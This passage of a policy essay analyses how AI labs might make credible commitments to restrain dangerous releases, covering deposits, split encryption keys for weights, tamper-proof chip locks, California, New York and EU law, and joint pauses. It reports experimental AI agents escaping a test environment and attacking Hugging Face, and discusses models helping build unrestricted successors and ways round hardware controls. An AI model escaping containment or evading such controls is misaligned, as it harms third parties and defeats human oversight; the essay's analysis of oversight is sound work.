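Outsiders may also misjudge what a hostage is worth to its giver. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives the example of King Stephen of England, who took John Marshal's second son, William, to guarantee an agreement. John prepared for a siege instead. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to do it. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, so those shares would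 make a similarly poor hostage, especially if forfeited shares went to charity.

The custodian must also return the deposit eventually. Patell and Guest warn that an actor could wait until it had its money back and then do what it had promised not to do. A distant return date does not solve this. Suppose a deposit of 40 earns 5 per cent a year and the custodian returns it with interest after ten years. To a lab with an annual discount factor of 0.8, the returned sum is worth only about 7 today, so the threat of losing it would not deter a release worth 20.

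Patell and Guest's most promising answer is to deposit something that its owner can keep using. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Similarly, a lab could let a data centre operator cut off its chips if the lab broke its promise. The lab would feel the loss immediately, however long the promise had left to run. But an operator that depends on the lab's rent would be reluctant to cut it off.

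Mistakes create a different problem. If there is a probability q each year that the custodian wrongly takes the deposit of a lab that has kept its promise, keeping the promise is no longer free, and the condition becomes

(p − q)D ≥ g

With p at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the deposit for a gain of 20 rises from 40 to 50. An honest lab would then lose 5 a year on average, more than the 4 a year it gains from being trusted, so it would refuse to sign. If q were 0.01, the deposit would be about 41 and the average loss only 0.4. The risk of losing a hostage despite behaving honestly may be why real hostages tend to be small. Raub notes that the simplest model predicts people would willingly post hostages of any size, since they never expect to lose them. In practice, employees who agree to repay their training costs if they leave early usually agree to repay only part.

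Clear triggers reduce these mistakes. Anyone can check whether a lab has published a model's weights, but experts may disagree for months about whether its safeguards are adequate. The agreement should also settle what happens if the judges cannot decide. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 United Nations resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, under which sanctions returned automatically a set period after a complaint of significant non-performance unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A lab's deposit could likewise be lost unless a panel voted to return it. The lab would then gain nothing by prolonging the dispute, but would run a greater risk of losing the money unfairly.

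Whoever judges a breach should not receive the money. Raub distinguishes what a hostage is worth to its giver from what it is worth to its holder, and a holder who would profit from a forfeit has a reason to declare a breach that never happened. But a holder who gets nothing from a forfeit may be too easy to bribe. In Schelling's house-sale example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet. Schelling suggested betting with many people, or using a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

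### Splitting the key to a model

A lab could also encrypt a model's weights and split the key among several people, so that no one could use the model alone. Schelling mentions two rough versions of this: partners tear a treasure map in half, or one carries the gun and the other the ammunition. If either half of the map is lost, the other is useless. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids this problem by, for example, dividing a key among three people so that any two can recover it.

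Suppose the key is 50. The lab picks a random number, say 7, and adds it to the key once, twice and three times to get 57, 64 and 71. It keeps 57, gives 64 to an insurer and 71 to a government institute, and destroys its record of the other numbers. If the lab and the institute later agree to use the model, they can see that two steps make 14, so one step is 7 and the key is 57 − 7 = 50. The lab alone cannot find the key, because the step could have been any number. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, so that a single share gives nothing away. If three holders must agree, the shares lie on a curve instead of a straight line.)

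Requiring more holders to agree blocks more dangerous releases but also more safe ones. Suppose five outsiders hold shares, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving a safe release and a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one. If all five must agree, they will almost never approve a dangerous release, but they will approve only 59 per cent of safe ones. If any three are enough, they will approve 99 per cent of safe releases and about 6 per cent of dangerous ones.

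All this protects only the encrypted copy. The lab once had the weights in readable form and may have kept another copy. The holders may also lose control the first time they use their shares. If they decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer, whoever runs that computer can copy the weights and use them from then on without the holders.

Even a lab with no other copy can, like John Marshal, make another. Locking a model away therefore imposes the cost of retraining and a delay. This would not stop a lab that expected to earn billions, but the delay could still be useful. If retraining took four months and someone else was going to publish an equivalent model in six, the lock would cover four of the six months in which restraint could protect anyone.

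### Locks on the chips

Hardware could make it harder to copy the weights and could limit what a lab trains next. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The second processor could encrypt a model's weights so that only other approved devices could read them. It could also block computations that broke a rule, such as a limit on the computing power used in training.

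Petrie and colleagues suggest that the owners of such chips could use them to make binding commitments, which would work as follows:

- The owner chooses a rule and a fixed term. Until the term ends, not even the owner can remove the rule.
- The chips prove to other parties that the rule is in force, so nobody has to take the owner's word for it.
- An owner can make its commitment depend on others making the same one.
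- Owners promise to renew well before the term ends, so that a failure to renew gives everyone else some warning.

Conditional adoption is the hardest of these to build into a chip, because one party has to go first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties take turns binding a few chips at a time. If two labs with 100,000 chips each take turns binding 10,000, a lab whose rival stops has tied up at most 10,000 more chips than the rival has. Renewing commitments early also limits the damage. If commitments last twelve months and each lab has to renew after nine, a lab that decides to leave gives its rivals three months' notice.

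Fixed terms also limit the harm from a badly written rule, since a lab that has bound itself by mistake only has to wait for the term to end. But the term must last longer than the temptation it is meant to restrain, because a lab that expects to profit from a release for years can easily wait out a three-month lock.

An alternative is to let an outsider switch the chips off. Petrie and colleagues explain why the outsider should do this with licences that expire rather than a stop signal. The owner controls what reaches the chips, so it could block a signal, but it cannot forge a new licence. The owner then depends on whoever issues the licences, whereas a binding commitment needs nobody's continuing approval.

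Most of this is still only proposed. Petrie and colleagues call their mechanisms rough sketches and are not sure that all of them are practical or even desirable. The table compares what they said was available in April 2025 with what they proposed.

| Purpose | Available in April 2025 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Proving what a chip is doing | Encryption and security checks on single AI chips, but not yet across several working together | Verifiable records of an entire training run |
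| Monitoring the chip | Open-source security modules that engineers could adapt | A standard second processor in every enclosure |
| Preventing tampering | Seals, sensors and cameras | An enclosure that even a hostile government could not open undetected |
| Testing a model without revealing it | A prototype that also kept the test questions secret | Tests during training that could stop a dangerous run |

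They expected the strongest physical protection and the software for checking complex claims to take several years. In February 2026, Patell and Guest still cited that estimate.

Even finished devices could enforce only promises about how large a model a lab trains or which computers run it, but not a promise that only honest people will use it. A chip cannot detect whether someone looking for software flaws wants to repair or exploit them.

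A lab could also buy or rent chips without the locks. Aarne and Petrie (2025) concede in their companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that an actor willing to break rules openly could move its work to other chips. They see more value in preventing an existing model's weights from leaving the approved devices. The lab could then start again elsewhere, but without that model. Stopping it from starting again would require someone to track nearly all powerful AI chips, which no lab can arrange alone.

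Strong locks could also put honest parties at a disadvantage, because a rival that secretly found a way round them would be free while the others remained bound. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement under which chips only report what they are doing might last longer than one under which they enforce the rules. Honest parties could respond as soon as they detected cheating, so a party considering it would expect to gain less.

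### When a model helps build its successor

Promising restraint is hardest for an actor so far ahead that others could no longer punish it. Schelling wrote that a country close to having an irresistible surprise weapon might want to renounce the weapon, if there were a way, because its enemy might otherwise attack while it still could. Patell and Guest consider the same problem for a United States whose AI would let it threaten other countries' survival.

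They show why a country cannot prove it is peaceful by spending money in advance. An aggressive country gains more from being trusted than a peaceful one does, because it can use the time to prepare its attack, so it will pay whatever the peaceful one would. The patient lab in the earlier example could prove its patience by a sacrifice only because it valued trust more than the impatient lab did. A forfeitable deposit avoids this problem. If the deposit is at least as large as the gain from aggression, even an aggressive country will keep its promise, so its adversaries do not need to know which kind of country it is.

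A deposit that size may be politically impossible, and a country with overwhelming power might take it back by force. As a partial answer, Patell and Guest suggest that the custodian could destroy the deposit as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike both the custodian and its intended victim at the same time. A lab is very unlikely to rob a bank, but one with an outstanding hacking model might be able to steal the shares of a key from poorly protected computers.

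Intentions can also change. In Patell and Guest's model, an adversary decides whether to start a war now or trust a promise that a later government might abandon. If it would lose 10 from war and 100 from being dominated, it will choose war once it thinks the promise is more than 10 per cent likely to be abandoned. Patell and Guest think the real problem is easier, because adversaries do not know whether overwhelming power is possible and may need reassurance only until they catch up. Leading labs are only months apart, so a lab's deposit might not have to last long either.

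Even if every lock worked, a model that obeys a restriction could still help its developer design a successor that doesn't. Patell and Guest suggest a chain in which each system refuses to help build a successor unless it has the same restriction. But developers cannot yet make even one model follow a rule reliably, and if the chain worked, they might be unable to correct a rule that turned out to be wrong. A simpler idea is to extend the penalty to attempts to build an unrestricted system, but the promise would then depend once more on how likely outsiders are to notice a breach.

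Labs already face a simple version of this problem, because new models replace old ones quickly. If Anthropic had put down a deposit that it would forfeit only for a general release of Mythos Preview, it could have released Fable 5 to everyone and still got the full deposit back. If the deposit had covered any model with the same hacking ability, the custodian would have had to decide in June whether Fable 5's filters were good enough.

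## Law and agreements between competing companies

Unlike putting down a deposit or installing locked chips, obeying a law is not optional for a lab. Legislators can require a lab to follow whatever safety policy it has published, or they can set a standard that every lab must meet. The choice matters most when a lab wants to weaken its policy, because under the first kind of law it can loosen its own obligations by rewriting the policy.

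### Holding a lab to its own policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly holds labs to policies they write themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used over 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it deals with catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on every new model by the day it releases the model, even if only to selected customers.

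SB 53 does not require any particular level of safety. A developer must describe its danger thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors, but it chooses all of them. It may change them at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it required only that the company explain the change.

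This still improves on a purely voluntary policy. A lab now breaks the law if it ignores its framework or misleads the public about following it, so one that wants to release a dangerous model has to change its policy openly or risk a penalty. The law also protects employees who assess the risk of serious incidents if they report dangers or violations to the authorities. It therefore makes breaches easier to notice, but adds little to their financial cost.

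Fining labs for breaking their own policies also gives them a reason to promise less. A lab could avoid most of the risk of a fine by promising only to consider a pause at a defined threshold, instead of pledging to pause.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert help with weapons of mass destruction, models that escape control, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It does not seem to cover a criminal who directs a model through an attack step by step, even though misuse by people was a main reason for restricting Mythos. The law exempts information that the public can already get elsewhere, but only from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A lab that argues somebody else will release the same thing anyway therefore cannot use the exemption by pointing to a competitor's model.

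### How New York's standard became a disclosure rule

New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with a new one. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the changes brought the act closer to California's law, with published frameworks at its centre.

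According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it and share enforcement with the attorney general.

California's law shrank in a similar way. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An early California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes a version that required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. A later analysis for the Legislature records a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Both states' laws require labs to disclose a good deal but let them decide whether to release their models.

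### California's first cases

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Such disputes are hard to settle because the company wrote the rule it must obey and can claim to know best what the rule means.

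A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law generally treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Legislators had narrowed the definition before passing the bill. OpenAI had opposed the law earlier but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

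California then turned to older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded documents from OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued in November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

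Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state wants damages and a court order to stop the risky testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified. If the state wins, laws against misleading customers could make a lab's public safety statements more like commitments, and a court order would bind OpenAI more tightly than a small fine would.

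### The European Union's hybrid

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on labs regardless of their own policies. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that these duties raise the minimum level of safety for all developers at once.

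The Act does not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk. A code of practice published in July 2025 partly fills this gap. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet their duties. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they consider acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risk is within that level.

A signatory sets that level itself, much as a lab does under SB 53. But it must send its framework and any changes to the EU's AI Office, and it still has a legal duty to reduce the risk after rewriting the framework. The European Commission could therefore object to a weaker framework, whereas California's attorney general could object only to a missing or misleading explanation.

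| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What the developer publishes | Its framework and a report on each new model | Its framework, on California's pattern | Summaries where these help to assess or reduce risk; the AI Office gets fuller versions |
| May it weaken its policy? | Yes, with a published justification within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must still meet the Act's own duties |
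| Who enforces | The attorney general alone | The attorney general and a new state office | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Record by early December 2026 | A watchdog's complaint about OpenAI; the state's own suit cites other laws | None, as it has not started | Four months of power to fine |

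### Fines and the profit from a release

The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Suppose a company of this size could earn an extra $400 million (an invented figure) by releasing a model three months before its safeguards were ready. To recover all of that in fines, California would have to prove 400 separate violations, each fined at the maximum.

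The European penalty is much larger. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, annual turnover would be $68 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion. The expected fine exceeds the extra profit if the company thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that the Commission will catch it and impose the maximum. This condition is hard to meet because regulators seldom start with the maximum. The Act also bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, which for a fast-growing company is much lower than the current rate.

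The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order may deter more than a fine because it removes the future profit from the release, however large. Such orders work for hosted models but not for published weights, as the US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models illustrated.

### Legislators have second thoughts

A law makes a lab's promise credible only if the lab expects the law to survive. Legislators face the same problem as the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. Once people have acted on a rule, or failed to prepare for it, enforcing it may no longer seem best.

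The EU, for example, has delayed part of its AI Act. The Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or who gets a loan. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most such systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

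The Commission had a good reason to propose the delay, since the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Legislators in 2024 might well have written an exception for late standards if somebody had suggested it. The delay therefore counts partly as learning under the test for telling temptation from learning. But anyone involved who expected the deadline to move also had less reason to hurry.

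Suppose it costs a company 2 to prepare for a deadline, and an unprepared company loses 5 if the regulator enforces it. The company should prepare only if it thinks the chance of a postponement is below 60 per cent. If many companies wait, enforcement would force useful products off the market, so the regulator has a stronger reason to postpone. If it does, the companies that prepared on time have spent money that their competitors saved, and they may be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

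Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change, for example by having new ones take effect only after two years. A delay stops legislators from exploiting decisions that people have already made. The AI Act delayed most duties for high-risk AI systems by two years, which gave the companies that would bear the costs time to argue against them. Postponing a duty that has never applied is also easier than repealing one that companies already meet.

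The amendment left the duties on general-purpose models in place and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images, so it was only partly a retreat. The cuts to the American bills came from bargaining between legislators, governors and companies with different aims, whereas time inconsistency concerns a single actor whose own best plan changes.

Another weakness of state laws such as SB 53 is that federal law can override them. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was before Congress in November 2026. A lab may prefer a federal law because it hopes for a gentler rule than the state's, or because it wants a dependable rule for everybody.

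### What a penalty can do between two labs

Labs could also try to restrain one another by agreement. Suppose two labs each decide whether to release a dangerous model or wait. The payoffs below are invented, with Lab A's listed first.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | 4 and 4 | 0 and 5 |
| Lab A releases | 5 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

Both labs prefer both waiting, which gives them 4 each, to both releasing, which gives them 2 each. But a lab gets 5 instead of 4 by releasing if the other waits, and 2 instead of 0 by releasing if the other also releases. Each therefore releases whatever it expects the other to do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

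Now suppose the labs agree to wait, and a lab that releases expects a penalty of more than 1. Releasing alone then brings less than 4, so neither lab wants to be the first to break the agreement. But if the expected penalty is 1.5, a lab that is sure the other will release still does better by releasing too, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0. A penalty of this size can keep the labs waiting if they already trust each other to wait, but it doesn't give them a reason for that trust. An expected penalty above 2 does, because waiting is then better whatever the other lab does.

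Many labs would sign only if the agreement freed them as soon as a competitor broke it. This condition protects an honest lab from a payoff of 0, but it also removes the penalty when both labs release, so mutual release remains a stable outcome however large the penalty is. Anthropic's current promises, which apply only if competitors are careful or far behind, have the same weakness.

As with a deposit, the penalty must be larger if breaches are hard to detect. What the other labs or an inspector need to observe depends on the promise:

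- For a promise not to release, they need to see who can use the model. A public release is obvious, but a private sale to a few customers is not.
- For a promise not to train, they need to know what the lab's chips are doing, including chips that it rents from others.
- For a promise to stop when a model becomes dangerous, they need the test results, and some assurance that the lab tried hard to find the danger.
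- For an agreement that lapses after a breach, they need to know which lab broke it first.

Slower detection also calls for a larger penalty. If a secret training run earns a lab another 1 for every month it goes unnoticed, the penalty needed to deter it is six times as large if inspectors take six months to find it rather than one.

### Pausing when a test finds danger

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for a joint pause. Labs would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the other labs, which would pause work on similar models. The labs would then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume work only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

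A pause would cover developing the model and similar ones, releasing them, giving access to similar models already on the market, and publishing related research. Nobody can restrict access to weights that are already public, so Alaga and Schuett say that participating labs should not publish the weights of their most advanced models. They also advise labs to plan other uses for idle computers and to avoid promising release dates, since such a promise is also a commitment and makes restraint harder.

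The shared pause changes a lab's reasons for testing. In the two-lab game, a lab that finds a danger and stops alone gets 0, so it might prefer not to look very hard. If the other lab stops too, both get 4. But a lab that has fallen behind could hold up the leader by failing a test on purpose, or by setting one that its own weaker model fails, so an independent auditor would have to confirm the result before anyone else stopped.

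Alaga and Schuett leave open the hardest definitions, which are how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and which other models count as similar. These definitions determine how often labs would have to pause. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Most of the disagreement is likely to be about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

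### Pledges that only signatories can break

Punishing every lab that takes a risk can itself do harm. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues studied this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies that earn the most. They extended an earlier model of a race between AI developers, described in *To regulate or not* (2019). In that race, some players always take precautions and others never do, and careless players risk discovery at each step. With an invented risk of 5 per cent per step, a careless player would have a 64 per cent chance of being discovered during a 20-step race.

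Han and colleagues found that punishing all risk-taking can lead to over-regulation, since some risks are worth taking for the innovation they bring. They then let developers choose between acting independently and signing a binding pledge to act safely, and only signatories who broke the pledge were punished. In a short race, this led to good outcomes for society in every situation they considered, whether other developers or an institution punished the violators.

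Agreeing to be punished for cheating can be the better choice even for a lab that cares only about money. Suppose that in the two-lab game the pledge takes effect only if both labs sign, and a lab that cheats then loses 3. A lab that refuses to sign gets 2. A lab that signs expects 4 if the other signs too, and loses nothing by signing if the other refuses, because the pledge never takes effect.

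This reasoning is weaker when a third lab does not sign and can take the signatories' customers. The payoffs also exclude harm to people outside the race. If two labs would each earn more if both released a hacking model than if both withheld it, they have no reason to sign, however much damage the model would do to others.

The July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help solve this problem, but it was signed by employees and doesn't commit their companies to anything. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need for slower development with the White House. In June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. Labs give up little by expressing such support before anyone proposes a specific rule, but doing so makes it harder for them to claim later that they objected to the whole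 idea.

### Whether competitors may agree to stop

A joint pause could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since the labs would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

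Courts may not accept safety as a defence for agreements that limit competition. An engineering association once argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because cheap engineering was dangerous. The court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition leads to better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, since the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, and might spend years in court even if it won.

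The legal risk depends on the design. The table sets Felstead's assessment beside the four versions that Alaga and Schuett propose.

| Version of the pause | What makes labs stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each lab decides alone |
| Joint agreement | A promise to the other labs | High, as a court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor who tests several labs' models | Lower than for a joint agreement, but one lab's failed test still stops another's work |
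| Legal requirement | A statute | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Of the three versions that labs could set up themselves, stronger commitments carry more legal risk. Felstead points out that the notifications, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work are also evidence that the labs made an agreement. Labs that follow Schelling's advice to make a commitment visible could therefore give a plaintiff the best evidence against them.

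There is good reason for the law to treat a joint pause with suspicion. In the two-lab game, each lab earns 4 if both wait and 2 if both compete. The payoffs would be the same if the labs were a cartel that delayed better products so that customers kept paying for old ones. Several sellers of a durable good can keep its price high when a single seller could not, and a pause would give them a good excuse for doing so. Felstead accepts this and wants a narrow exception for safety, with conditions that prevent labs from using it as cover for collusion.

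On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The case was less than three months old in early December, and antitrust cases of this size usually take years, so it offers little guidance on the law. The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement, and executives can share an opinion without making one. The companies may be most vulnerable where their statements were conditional. Anthropic wrote in June that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and a lawyer could describe that as an offer.

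The same Associated Press report says Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right about different activities. Felstead lists many ways for labs to cooperate, including joint tests, warnings about incidents and shared technical standards. Six large companies already exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. None of this requires them to stop selling anything, so it is much easier to defend than a pause.

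Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Labs can learn from guidance which kinds of cooperation the federal agencies consider acceptable, without an already concentrated industry getting a general licence to cooperate. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results.

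A binding pause needs more protection than federal guidance can give. Guidance does not stop state attorneys general or private customers from suing, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' case. The agencies can also withdraw it, as they did in 2024 with their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. By June 2026 they were still asking the public what should replace those guidelines. A lab that joined a five-year pause because of guidance would be relying on several future administrations to keep it in place. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that orders labs to stop at defined thresholds, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

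### What the Paris Call requires

Governments and labs have signed one joint declaration, though it commits them to much less than a pause. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The declaration has no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

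Shared alerts could help labs learn about one another's accidents, which is part of what they would need to enforce an agreement. But the declaration sets no penalty for a signatory that releases a dangerous model, and each signatory can decide for itself that outside testing is not appropriate. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.
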